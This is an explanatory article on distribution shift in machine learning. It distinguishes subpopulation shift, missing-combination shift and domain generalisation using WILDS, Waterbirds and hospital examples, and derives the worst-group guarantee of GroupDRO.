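# Subpopulation shift, domain generalisation and where GroupDRO fits

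## Familiar groups in new proportions, and environments never seen

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Much of the research concerns two forms. In subpopulation shift, the new data contain the same kinds of example as the training data, but in different proportions. In domain generalisation, the new data come from a source, such as a hospital or a camera, that contributed no training data.

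A program that flags toxic comments on news sites faces the first problem. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, trained such a classifier on a collection of 448,000 online comments. Annotations record which comments mention any of eight demographic identities, including female, Muslim, Black and LGBTQ, and all eight occur in the training comments. The classifier judged 92.2% of the test comments correctly, but 56.0% in the group where it did worst. The Stanford AI Lab's public introduction to the work gives an example of the mistakes behind such a gap, in which a model may flag a harmless comment as toxic when it mentions Black people.

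A tumour detector used at a new hospital has to work in an environment absent from its training data. Koh and colleagues trained a model to recognise breast cancer in small patches of lymph node tissue, using slides from several hospitals, and then tested it on slides from another hospital. Accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from the new one. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%. Laboratories stain their slides differently, and earlier work on similar data suggests that staining accounts for most of the variation between hospitals. The drop is probably larger than it would be at a typical new hospital, because Koh and colleagues chose the hospital whose patches looked most unlike the rest for the test.

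The two failures have different causes, though they look alike in the results. The toxicity classifier had training examples from every group but learned too little from some of them, whereas the tumour detector had none from the new hospital.

### Loss, groups and two kinds of accuracy

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible example, where an example is an input $x$ (a comment, an image) together with its correct label $y$. A loss function $\ell$ scores a single prediction, with higher numbers for worse ones. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is the error rate. Because the 0-1 loss jumps between two values, it has no useful slope for a training algorithm to follow, so practitioners train on a smooth substitute, usually cross-entropy, and keep the 0-1 loss for testing.

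Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train. "Risk" means expected loss over a whole distribution, and "empirical" means that the training sample stands in for that distribution. Given $N$ training examples, ERM looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

This formula doesn't include where an example came from, so we need two more terms. A domain, or environment, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, camera or region. A group, or subpopulation, is a set of examples that someone has defined in advance to optimise or measure performance on it. Groups often combine the label with some attribute of the input. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by placing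 photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. Bird type and background together give four groups. Most of the waterbirds appear over water, which makes the background a spurious attribute, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere.

Grouping the terms of the ERM average shows why small groups fare badly. If group $g$ has $n_g$ examples and average loss $L_g$, the quantity that ERM minimises equals

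$$\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N} L_g$$

so each group counts in proportion to its size. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training photographs, or 1.2% of the total weight. A model that got all 56 wrong and everything else right would reach 98.8% accuracy on the training set.

Average accuracy is the share of correct answers over all examples, so it depends on the proportions of the groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is zero in the example above. It does not change when the groups grow or shrink relative to one another. It does depend on who defined the groups and how, and it can be noisy when the worst group is small. In a group of 56, a single photograph changes the group's accuracy by almost two percentage points.

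### One notation for both settings

Koh and colleagues describe both problems with the same few symbols. Take a collection of domains numbered $1$ to $D$, and let $P_d$ be the distribution of data from domain $d$. Training data and test data are both mixtures of these distributions, with different weights:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

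The weights in each mixture are non-negative and sum to one. The training domains are those with a positive training weight, and the test domains those with a positive test weight:

$$\mathcal{D}^{\text{train}} = \{d : q_d^{\text{train}} > 0\}, \qquad \mathcal{D}^{\text{test}} = \{d : q_d^{\text{test}} > 0\}$$

(The paper mistakenly prints the test weight in both definitions.) In subpopulation shift, every test domain is also a training domain, $\mathcal{D}^{\text{test}} \subseteq \mathcal{D}^{\text{train}}$, but the weights differ. In domain generalisation, the training and test domains are disjoint, $\mathcal{D}^{\text{train}} \cap \mathcal{D}^{\text{test}} = \emptyset$. Here "domain" means a component of the mixture, which is a group of comments for the toxicity classifier and a hospital for the tumour detector.

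An invented case with three clinics makes the difference concrete.

| Data | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| First test set | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | Subpopulation shift |
| Second test set | 0 | 0 | 1 | Domain generalisation |

Suppose a model errs on 5% of patients from clinic A and 20% of patients from clinic B. Its error on the training mixture is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20%, or 9.5%. On the first test set, its error rises to 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20%, or 17%, although neither clinic has changed. Anyone who knew the two error rates and the new weights could have calculated the 17% in advance. The error on the second test set is the error at clinic C, which can't be calculated from the rates at A and B.

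The calculation and its notation assume that each $P_d$ stays fixed and only the weights change. If clinic B buys a new scanner between training and testing, its data no longer come from the same $P_d$, so clinic B is a new domain under an old label. Real problems can also fall between the two definitions, with some test domains familiar and others new. Four of the ten WILDS datasets combine the two shifts by design.

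The usual goals differ as well. For subpopulation shift, researchers typically try to minimise the highest error over the test groups. One reason is fairness, since a comment filter that works for most people but fails for a small minority is still a poor filter. Another is that the future proportions are unknown, and a group that is rare now may become common. The classifier usually isn't told which group a test example belongs to. In the toxicity task, group annotations are available during training, but the model receives only the text at test time.

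Domain generalisation usually aims for low average error on new domains. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as finding the predictor with the lowest expected loss on a test domain unavailable during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) instead states the aim as controlling risk in the worst of the possible test environments, and adds that this is hopeless if "possible" includes environments with arbitrary labels. The two aims are the same for a single new hospital but can favour different models across fifty.

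### Where the two problems came from

The two problems grew out of separate lines of work. The unseen-domain problem began in 2011 with *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, in which Blanchard, Lee and Scott considered a laboratory that measures tens of thousands of cells from each patient's blood and needs to pick out the lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell relevant to leukaemia. Experts did this by hand, drawing boundaries on scatter plots. The measurements vary between patients for biological and technical reasons, so boundaries that suit one patient may not suit the next. Experts had already labelled cells from many past patients, and the task was to label a new patient's cells without any expert labels for that patient.

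Their formal version treats each patient as a distribution and assumes that all patients, past and future, are independent draws from one underlying distribution over distributions, which links the new domain to the old ones. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, they proved that the error of their method approaches the best achievable as the numbers of patients and of cells per patient grow. The classifier receives each cell along with the new patient's whole unlabelled sample, so that its decision rule can adjust to that patient. In a trial with 10 training patients and 25 test patients, the method misclassified 2.29% of the test cells, against 2.32% for a single classifier trained on all the training patients' pooled data. This gain is very small, and the lasting contribution was formulating the problem.

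Blanchard and colleagues called the task "learning marginal predictors" in 2011. The name "domain generalisation" appears two years later in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, by Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), and again in the successor to the 2011 paper, *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017). Muandet and colleagues distinguished the problem from domain adaptation, in which a learner tunes the classifier to data from the target domain and has to repeat the work for every new patient. They wanted one classifier that would serve new patients without retraining, so they transformed the inputs to make the training domains as similar as possible while keeping the information needed to predict the label. Their method also needs a link between old and new domains. They assumed that the relation between input and label is stable across domains,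 or changes smoothly as the inputs change.

Work on subpopulation shift grew out of fairness research and robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that plans for the worst case within a stated set of possibilities. In an early formulation, an adversary reweights the training examples, within a limit, to make the model's loss as high as possible, and the learner minimises that worst-case loss. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this achieves surprisingly little for classification. Under the 0-1 loss, each prediction is either right or wrong, so the adversary does best by shifting weight onto the misclassified examples, and the damage depends only on how many there are. The classifier with the fewest errors on the training distribution therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, except where the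 adversary can push the error to 100%.

Hu and colleagues' remedy was to restrict the adversary. The user sorts the training data into categories, and the adversary may change the proportions of the categories but not the data within each one. This is the fixed-$P_d$ assumption of the mixture notation. The user has to choose the categories using knowledge of what might change, such as class labels or the times and places at which the data were collected. On a standard dataset called "adult", with examples grouped by class, ERM had an error of 15.3% on the original proportions and 30.4% on the worst proportions the adversary was allowed to choose. Their method had a higher error on the original proportions, 18.7%, but its error rose only to 19.1% in the worst case.

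Sagawa and colleagues applied this approach to large neural networks and removed the adversary's budget, so that it may choose any mixture of the groups. They were concerned with spurious attributes as well as fairness. In one of their tasks, a model must decide whether two sentences contradict each other. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are associated with contradiction in the training data because of how crowdworkers wrote the sentences. A model can score well on average by looking for those words, but it will do badly on contradictions that lack them. If groups are defined by label and attribute, those contradictions form their own group, and the model's error on that group measures the weakness.

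WILDS, whose lead authors include Sagawa, presented the two problems together in a common notation. It also tested methods developed for each problem on datasets of both kinds. One of these methods was GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which trains a model to minimise its loss on whichever training group has the highest loss. When every test group occurs in the training data, the highest loss on the underlying group distributions is an upper limit on the average loss under any new group proportions. As Zhao points out, the method cannot protect a group that is absent from training, such as a new hospital. Researchers have still used GroupDRO in both settings. When is minimising the loss of the worst training group the right preparation for new data, and what should replace it when it is not?

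## How to tell which shift a problem has

The answer depends on which shift the problem has, and a team can usually work that out before it trains anything. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the groups that the model will meet in deployment. Define them by the label and by any attribute that might change or that the model might use as a shortcut.
2. Count the training examples in each group.
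3. For every group with training examples, ask whether its data will look the same in deployment. If they won't, treat the deployment version as a new domain.
4. Classify the problem. If every group has training examples that still represent it, and only the proportions change, the problem is subpopulation shift. If a group has no examples, but each of its attribute values occurs elsewhere in the training data, it is missing-combination shift. If an attribute value or a data source is new, it is domain generalisation. If different groups give different answers, it is a mix.

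A hypothetical pneumonia detector reads chest X-rays. The hospital that will use it takes half of its images on portable scanners and half on fixed ones, and half of the patients scanned on each type have pneumonia. Combining diagnosis and scanner type gives four groups. The table shows three possible training sets of 4,000 images each.

| Group | Training set 1 | Training set 2 | Training set 3 |
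|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, portable scanner | 1,800 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Pneumonia, fixed scanner | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy, portable scanner | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Healthy, fixed scanner | 1,800 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Classification | Subpopulation shift | Missing-combination shift | Mix of familiar and new domains |

In training set 1 the scanner is a spurious attribute, perhaps because staff bring portable scanners to the sickest patients, but the set contains all four groups and only their proportions will change. Training set 3 contains no images from fixed scanners, so if the hospital used only fixed scanners, the problem would be pure domain generalisation.

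Listing the groups takes knowledge of the application, and the list is never complete. In *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) placed a coloured square in every training image and varied how often its colour matched the label, from 52% to 80% of the time. A 50% rate would have meant no relation, yet models picked up the colour even when the relation was weak. Rulers, ink markings and gel bubbles in real photographs of skin lesions can act in the same way, and nobody can annotate every such weak correlation.

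A group can be missing from a sample by chance. If it makes up one in 10,000 examples in the source distribution, it has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 10,000. A model trained on that sample has no examples of the group to learn from, so for practical purposes the group is unseen.

Step 3 needs information that isn't in the counts, such as whether anyone has replaced a scanner. If some images from the new hospital are available, the team can take equal numbers of old and new images from one group and train a classifier to distinguish old from new. Accuracy near 50% on held-out images means this classifier could not tell them apart. Much higher accuracy means something has changed, though the change may be harmless.

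### When only the combination is new

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, give a formal definition of missing-combination shift, which they call compositional shift. They describe each example by a list of attributes, with the label as one of them, so that a group $g$ is one combination of values. Let $\mathcal{G}^{\text{train}}$ and $\mathcal{G}^{\text{test}}$ be the combinations that occur in training and testing, and let $\mathcal{G}^{\times}$ be every combination that one can build from values seen individually in training. The shift has two conditions:

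$$p(x \mid g) = q(x \mid g) \;\text{ for all } g \in \mathcal{G}^{\times}$$

$$\mathcal{G}^{\text{test}} \not\subseteq \mathcal{G}^{\text{train}}, \qquad \mathcal{G}^{\text{test}} \subseteq \mathcal{G}^{\times}$$

Here $p$ is the training distribution and $q$ the test distribution. The first condition is the familiar assumption that each group's data stay the same between training and test. The second allows new combinations of attribute values but no new values. The running example is a version of Waterbirds whose training data contain waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water, but no waterbirds on land. The model must classify this missing combination at test time, having trained on waterbirds and land backgrounds only separately.

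This makes the problem easier in principle than meeting a completely new background, because the training data contain evidence about each part. Predicting well from that evidence requires methods that make further assumptions about how the parts combine.

Missing combinations become normal as the number of attributes grows. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has 40 yes-or-no attributes, and *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) points out that covering every combination would take over a trillion images. A team should therefore fill in only the combinations it expects to meet.

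### The same data, grouped differently

Which shift a problem has depends on both the dataset and the choice of groups. FMoW-WILDS, one of the mixed datasets in WILDS, is an example. Its task is to assign a satellite image to one of 62 categories of building or land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards, and both sets cover Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania.

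FMoW-WILDS has subpopulation shift when grouped by region, since all five regions occur in training but Africa and Oceania have far fewer images than the rest. It is a domain generalisation problem when grouped by year, since no test year occurs in training. A group defined by both, such as "Africa, 2017", is not a missing combination, because the year itself is new. Koh and colleagues therefore treat the dataset as a hybrid and test both shifts at once by measuring accuracy on later images in the region where accuracy is lowest.

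Grouping by a different attribute can change which shift a problem has. The WorldView-3 satellite sensor came into service in 2014, after the training period, so grouping by sensor would put its images in a new domain. Koh and colleagues looked for a sudden loss of accuracy when the sensor appeared but found a gradual decline over the years, which suggests that the new sensor was not the cause.

Hospitals can also be either kind of group. Bissoto and colleagues describe two ways of building environments from the same medical images. A researcher can make each medical centre its own environment and hold one out as an unseen domain, or put images from every centre into every environment and vary the proportions, so that the link between centre and diagnosis changes but no centre is new. CXRMultisite, a dataset of the second kind, combines chest X-rays from two hospitals so that 90% of the pneumonia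 patients come from one and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. Here the hospital is a spurious attribute in a subpopulation shift, whereas the new hospital in the tumour detector example was an unseen domain.

The choice of groups can be abused, because putting all the data in one group means no test group is ever unseen, while giving each example its own group makes every test group unseen. Since group distributions are assumed to be fixed, groups should be drawn just finely enough that each group's data will stay the same. For FMoW-WILDS, region alone is too coarse if African cities change between 2012 and 2017. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes joint shifts, where several things change together, as more common than not, so a team working with patient data should expect a mix of shifts.

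### A domain with a handful of examples

Koh and colleagues mention a case that fits neither definition well, in which a test domain occurs in training "at a very low frequency". A hospital with five images in the training set is formally a training domain, but a large network can fit those five images perfectly without learning anything that applies to the hospital's other patients.

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) use this continuum in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They call the shift low-data drift when an attribute value is much rarer in training than in testing, and unseen data shift when the value is absent from training, which they treat as the limit of the rare case. They also require training to contain at least two values of the attribute, so that the model has a chance to learn that the attribute does not matter. Training set 3 in the scanner example fails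 this requirement because it has only one type of scanner.

No fixed number of training examples separates a rare group from an unseen one. The threshold depends on how varied the group is and how much it shares with larger groups. A practical test is to train the model with and without the group's few examples and compare accuracy on held-out data from that group. If the examples make no difference, the team should plan as though the domain were unseen. The test needs enough held-out data to detect a difference, and rare groups often lack it.

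### Four types of subpopulation shift

Knowing that all the groups occur in training still leaves open what is wrong with their proportions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, distinguish four basic types. They view an input $x$ as made up of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which belong to the label itself, and attributes $a$, which do not. For a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape is core and the background is an attribute. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

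$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

Yang and colleagues assume that the first factor stays the same between training and testing. The second carries any bias in the attributes, and the third any bias in the classes. Each type of shift distorts one of these two factors:

| Type | Condition in training | Condition in testing |
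|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | $p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg p(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$ | The two are equal |
| Attribute imbalance | $p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg p(a' \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$ | The two are equal |
| Class imbalance | $p(y) \gg p(y')$ | The two are equal |
| Attribute generalisation | $p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = 0$ for some values of $a$ | Positive for every value of $a$ |

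With a spurious correlation, an attribute is much more common with one label than the core features alone would suggest, such as water backgrounds in photographs of waterbirds. The model becomes too confident of that label whenever it detects the attribute. With attribute imbalance, one attribute value is rare whatever the label, as when a dataset contains few night-time photographs of any bird. With class imbalance, one label is rare, which biases the model towards the common one. With attribute generalisation, the model has to handle an attribute value that does not appear in the training data.

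Most datasets combine several types. Yang and colleagues assign the first three to Waterbirds, and they measure the strength of each. For spurious correlation they use normalised mutual information, which compares what the attribute and the label reveal about each other with how uncertain each is alone:

$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A) + H(Y)}$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I$ is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. The ratio is 0 when the attribute carries no information about the label and 1 when it determines the label. It is 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA with hair colour as the label and gender as the attribute, and 0.53 for training set 1 in the scanner example. When the test set is balanced, *OOD-Chameleon* (2024) uses a simpler measure, the share of training examples in which label and attribute agree. For training set 1, this share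 is 3,600 out of 4,000, or 0.9. A share of 0.5 would mean no spurious correlation.

Yang and colleagues measure attribute imbalance and class imbalance by dividing the entropy of the attribute or class by its maximum, so 1 means perfectly even proportions. The classes in CXRMultisite score 0.12 because pneumonia is rare in that dataset. For attribute generalisation, they record whether any test group is missing from training.

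A yes to that question can describe different situations. NICO++ is a collection of photographs with 60 classes and six attributes, such as "grass" and "water". To create missing groups, Yang and colleagues removed from its training set every class-attribute pair with fewer than 75 images. The attributes still occur with other classes, so this is missing-combination shift. Another of their datasets, Living17, is closer to domain generalisation because its test set contains subclasses that never occur in training, as if a model trained on some dog breeds had to recognise others. They call all of this subpopulation shift, and papers in general label datasets inconsistently. The distinction matters because, in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, existing algorithms brought no gains over ERM on the datasets with missing groups.

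### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) measures two kinds of shift, which a single problem can have in any mixture. Diversity shift concerns features that occur in only one of the two environments, training or test. Correlation shift concerns features that occur in both but have a different relation to the label in each. Both cover only features that do not determine the label, such as the colour of an aeroplane.

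Let $z$ be a value of such a feature, with probability $p(z)$ in training and $q(z)$ in testing. Let $S$ be the set of values with zero probability in at least one environment, and $T$ the set of values with positive probability in both. For features with separate values, the two measures are

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{z \in S} |p(z) - q(z)|$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{z \in T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|$$

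For continuous features, integrals replace the sums over $z$. Both measures lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to values that are very rare in either environment. Ye and colleagues also assume that the labels have the same overall frequencies in training and testing, and they reweight the data where that is false.

Suppose that a team has training set 1 and the hospital adds a new model of scanner. Out of every 100 images, the numbers are as follows:

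| Scanner | Training: pneumonia | Training: healthy | Deployment: pneumonia | Deployment: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 45 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| Fixed | 5 | 45 | 16 | 16 |
| New model | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

Only the new model belongs to $S$. It has probability 0 in training and 0.36 in deployment, so

$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|0 - 0.36| = 0.18$$

Portable and fixed scanners belong to $T$. For portable ones the square root is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.32} = 0.4$. The probability of pneumonia falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and that of a healthy patient rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the differences add up to 0.8. The product is 0.32. Fixed scanners give the same number by symmetry, and therefore

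$$D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.32 + 0.32) = 0.32$$

The example has both shifts, and the team would need to deal with the unreliable scanner cue as well as the unfamiliar scanner.

Nobody has a table of every feature that differs between sets of photographs, so Ye and colleagues use a neural network to find the features. They take equal numbers of training and test images, balance the classes, and train the network to predict which environment each image came from. One part of the network condenses the image into eight numbers, and another part predicts the environment from those numbers and the image's label.

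Detecting correlation shift requires the label. Half of the images come from portable scanners both in training set 1 and in the hospital before the new scanner, so the scanner type alone doesn't help identify which environment an image came from. Combining it with the label does help, because images of healthy patients from portable scanners make up 5% of the training set and 25% of the hospital's images.

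After training, Ye and colleagues keep the eight-number features and discard the guesses. They estimate the density of each environment's features with kernel density estimation, a kind of smoothed histogram. Regions where either density is practically zero count towards diversity shift, and regions where both are clearly above zero count towards correlation shift. They approximate the two integrals by averaging over 10,000 randomly drawn points.

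PACS, where a model trains on some visual styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) and is tested on another, had an estimated diversity shift of 0.81 and no correlation shift. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits in red or green, with a link between colour and digit that reverses at test time. Its estimated diversity shift was 0.00 and its estimated correlation shift was 0.55. As a check, the link in the Colored MNIST test data was restored step by step to its training strength, and the estimated correlation shift fell from 0.67 to zero, as it should.

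The estimates are rougher on real images. The estimated diversity shift for the tumour data was 1.07, give or take 0.80, although the true value can't exceed 1. For NICO, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, the shifts can also be calculated by hand from the published counts. The training data contain 30 animals and 790 vehicles on snow, while the test set contains 90 animals and 10 vehicles on snow. The other three contexts are similarly imbalanced, in one direction or the other. With context as the feature, the hand calculation gives a correlation shift of 0.86 and no diversity shift. The network's estimates were 0.24 for correlation shift and 0.11 for diversity shift. The hand calculation uses the context labels, while the network has to learn the relevant features from a few thousand photographs.

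The method also requires labelled examples from the test environment. That suits researchers studying a finished benchmark, but a team with no data yet from its new hospital has to rely on the four-step procedure. Ye and colleagues intend the numbers as a guide to which algorithms are likely to help, not as a measure of difficulty. Most of the algorithms they tested beat ERM on at most one of the two kinds of dataset, so it helps to know which kind a problem resembles.

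### Where the schemes disagree

The three ways of describing a shift correspond only partly. In the last column of this table, the feature $z$ is the attribute itself.

| Situation | By the four-step procedure | Among the four types | Measure that rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups familiar, attribute tied to the label only in training | Subpopulation shift | Spurious correlation | Correlation shift |
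| All groups familiar, one attribute value rare in training | Subpopulation shift | Attribute imbalance | Neither |
| All groups familiar, one class rare in training | Subpopulation shift | Class imbalance | Neither, after reweighting |
| Values familiar, one combination absent | Missing-combination shift | Attribute generalisation | Correlation shift |
| New attribute value | Domain generalisation | Attribute generalisation | Diversity shift |

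Ye and colleagues' two measures, diversity shift and correlation shift, can both be zero even when a change in proportions is harmful. In the earlier example with clinics A and B, the model's error almost doubled when more patients came from clinic B. If half of the patients at each clinic have the disease, correlation shift is zero because clinic and diagnosis are unrelated in both environments. Diversity shift is also zero because both clinics occur in both environments.

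Correlation shift also changes little when a whole group is missing. It is 0.40 between training set 1 and the original hospital, which has two types of scanner. For training set 2, which has no pneumonia patients on fixed scanners, it is 0.45. The values are similar, but no reweighting can help in training set 2, because the missing group has no examples to reweight. Missing groups can also be easy to overlook in the usual illustrations of spurious correlation. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives the example of a training set that contains only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts. Six of the nine combinations of colour and shape have no examples, so by the counts this is missing-combination shift.

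Diversity shift is symmetric between training and testing, so it also counts groups that appear only in training. If clinic A closes and all future patients come from clinic B, diversity shift rises to 0.35, because clinic A made up 70% of the training data and none of the test data. The problem is still subpopulation shift, since the training data included clinic B.

The counts matter most for deciding whether GroupDRO offers any guarantee, because its objective includes only groups with training examples. The four types and two measures are more useful afterwards, for finding out why a model does badly on one of those groups or for comparing benchmarks.

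### How a wrong classification shows up

A team that treated FMoW-WILDS purely as subpopulation shift across regions would check its model on held-out images from the training years. Koh and colleagues' figures for ERM show how reassuring that check would be:

| Region | Accuracy, images before 2013 | Accuracy, images from 2016 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
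| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |

Accuracy for Africa was the second highest of any region in the training years and by far the lowest a few years later. A shortage of African training images doesn't fully explain the drop, since Oceania also had few images and held up much better. Koh and colleagues suggest that African infrastructure differs more from that of the data-rich regions and may have changed more over the period. The data within the group changed even though the group label stayed the same. The usual sign of this mistake is accuracy that is good on held-out data but collapses for the same group after deployment.

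The opposite mistake is to treat a neglected group as a new domain. The team might collect data from more sources, or train with a method designed for unseen environments, while the model still performs poorly on the group. Held-out data from the training sources already shows this gap. The toxicity classifier's test comments come from new articles, but they share the training data's platform and have similar group proportions, and the classifier still performed poorly on one group.

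Missing combinations are easy to overlook because an absent group can't lower a score. If the validation data come from the same source as training set 2, they contain no pneumonia patients on fixed scanners. Worst-group accuracy is then the minimum over three groups instead of four, and it may be higher than with training set 1, where the fourth group was present and difficult. Printing the number of validation examples beside each group's accuracy shows when a group is missing.

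Once a team has some labelled deployment data, it can directly test its judgement about which shift the problem has. Koh and colleagues retrained their FMoW-WILDS model on a training set of the same size, with half of the images from 2013 onwards. Accuracy on later images in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%. Retraining should have helped little if the later images were simply harder to classify, so much of the original drop in accuracy came from the shift.

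## What minimising the worst group's loss guarantees

A team with training data from every group often doesn't know in what proportions those groups will appear when the model is used. GroupDRO prepares the model for all possible proportions by minimising the worst group's loss, which is mathematically the same as minimising the worst loss over all mixtures of the groups.

### From every mixture to a single group

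Suppose that the training data contain $m$ groups with distributions $P_1, \dots, P_m$, and let $L_g(\theta)$ be the expected loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on group $g$. The mixture set (or convex hull) contains every distribution that the groups can form:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

In robust optimisation, the distributions that a model has to withstand form its uncertainty set. Sagawa and colleagues use the mixture set as the uncertainty set, so GroupDRO looks for the model with the lowest loss on its least favourable mixture:

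$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

The inner maximum runs over infinitely many mixtures. It simplifies because the loss on a mixture is the same mixture of the group losses, and a weighted average can't exceed its largest term:

$$\sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta) \;\le\; \sum_g q_g \max_h L_h(\theta) \;=\; \max_h L_h(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal when all the weight is on the worst group. Therefore

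$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta; x, y)] \;=\; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

In the earlier example, a model errs on 5% of patients at clinic A and 20% at clinic B. If a share $q$ of the patients comes from clinic B, the model's overall error is 5% + 15% × $q$, which is highest when every patient comes from clinic B. With more groups, the error is still linear in the groups' shares, so its maximum over the mixture set is at a corner, where every patient comes from a single group.

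*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) describes the same result as a game. An adversary who may choose any mixture of the training environments cannot cause a higher loss than one who must choose a single environment.

### One ceiling for every mixture

The guarantee follows directly. For any model and any test distribution $Q$ in the mixture set,

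$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta; x, y)] \;\le\; \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

This ceiling applies to every model, including one trained with ERM. What GroupDRO adds is a search for the model with the lowest ceiling.

Lowering the ceiling can reduce accuracy on the training mixture. Suppose a more balanced model errs on 12% of patients at clinic A and 13% at clinic B. Its error on the training mixture, in which 70% of patients come from clinic A, is 12.3%, compared with 9.5% for the original model. ERM would yield the original model, whereas GroupDRO would yield the balanced one, which lowers the ceiling from 20% to 13%. The balanced model has the lower error whenever more than half of the patients come from clinic B. A team that knows its future proportions would therefore do better to minimise the average loss under those proportions than the worst group's loss.

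A ceiling can also be valid but too high to be useful. If the labels at clinic B are so unreliable that no model can get below 20% error there, the objective doesn't distinguish 5% error at clinic A from 19%. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) discusses variants that subtract a baseline from each environment's loss so that noisy environments don't dominate.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that, under some technical conditions, a solution to the worst-case problem is a stationary point of a weighted average of the environment losses, with non-negative weights. (At a stationary point the slope is zero, as it is at a minimum.) GroupDRO is therefore closely related to ERM on reweighted groups, which limits what it can learn.

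The ceiling applies to whichever loss the team measures. Training usually uses cross-entropy, but a ceiling on cross-entropy also limits the error rate. When a model gets an example wrong, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy on that example is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the worst group's average cross-entropy is 0.2, the error rate on any mixture is at most 0.2/0.69, or 29%.

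### When the ceiling holds

The ceiling refers to the true loss on each group, which nobody observes directly. A team can rely on it under these conditions:

- Every group in the test data also occurs in the training data.
- Each group's data have the same distribution in training and testing.
- The measured loss on each group is close to the true loss.

Training set 2 in the scanner example shows why the training data has to include every group. A model could do well on the set's three groups by calling every image from a fixed scanner healthy, but it would then miss every pneumonia patient in the absent group.

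Changes within a group are harder to notice. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out that small groups are especially exposed, because a few examples may not represent the whole group. They enlarge the uncertainty set so that both the group proportions and the distribution within each group can change, the latter by a limited amount. Each example keeps its label but may move up to $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ in the network's internal representation, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $\epsilon$ is a setting the team chooses. Examples in a group of 56 can therefore move ten times as far as those in a group of 5,600. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) also combines changing proportions with changes inside each group. Allowing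 both gives a ceiling on the loss that covers more kinds of change but is usually higher.

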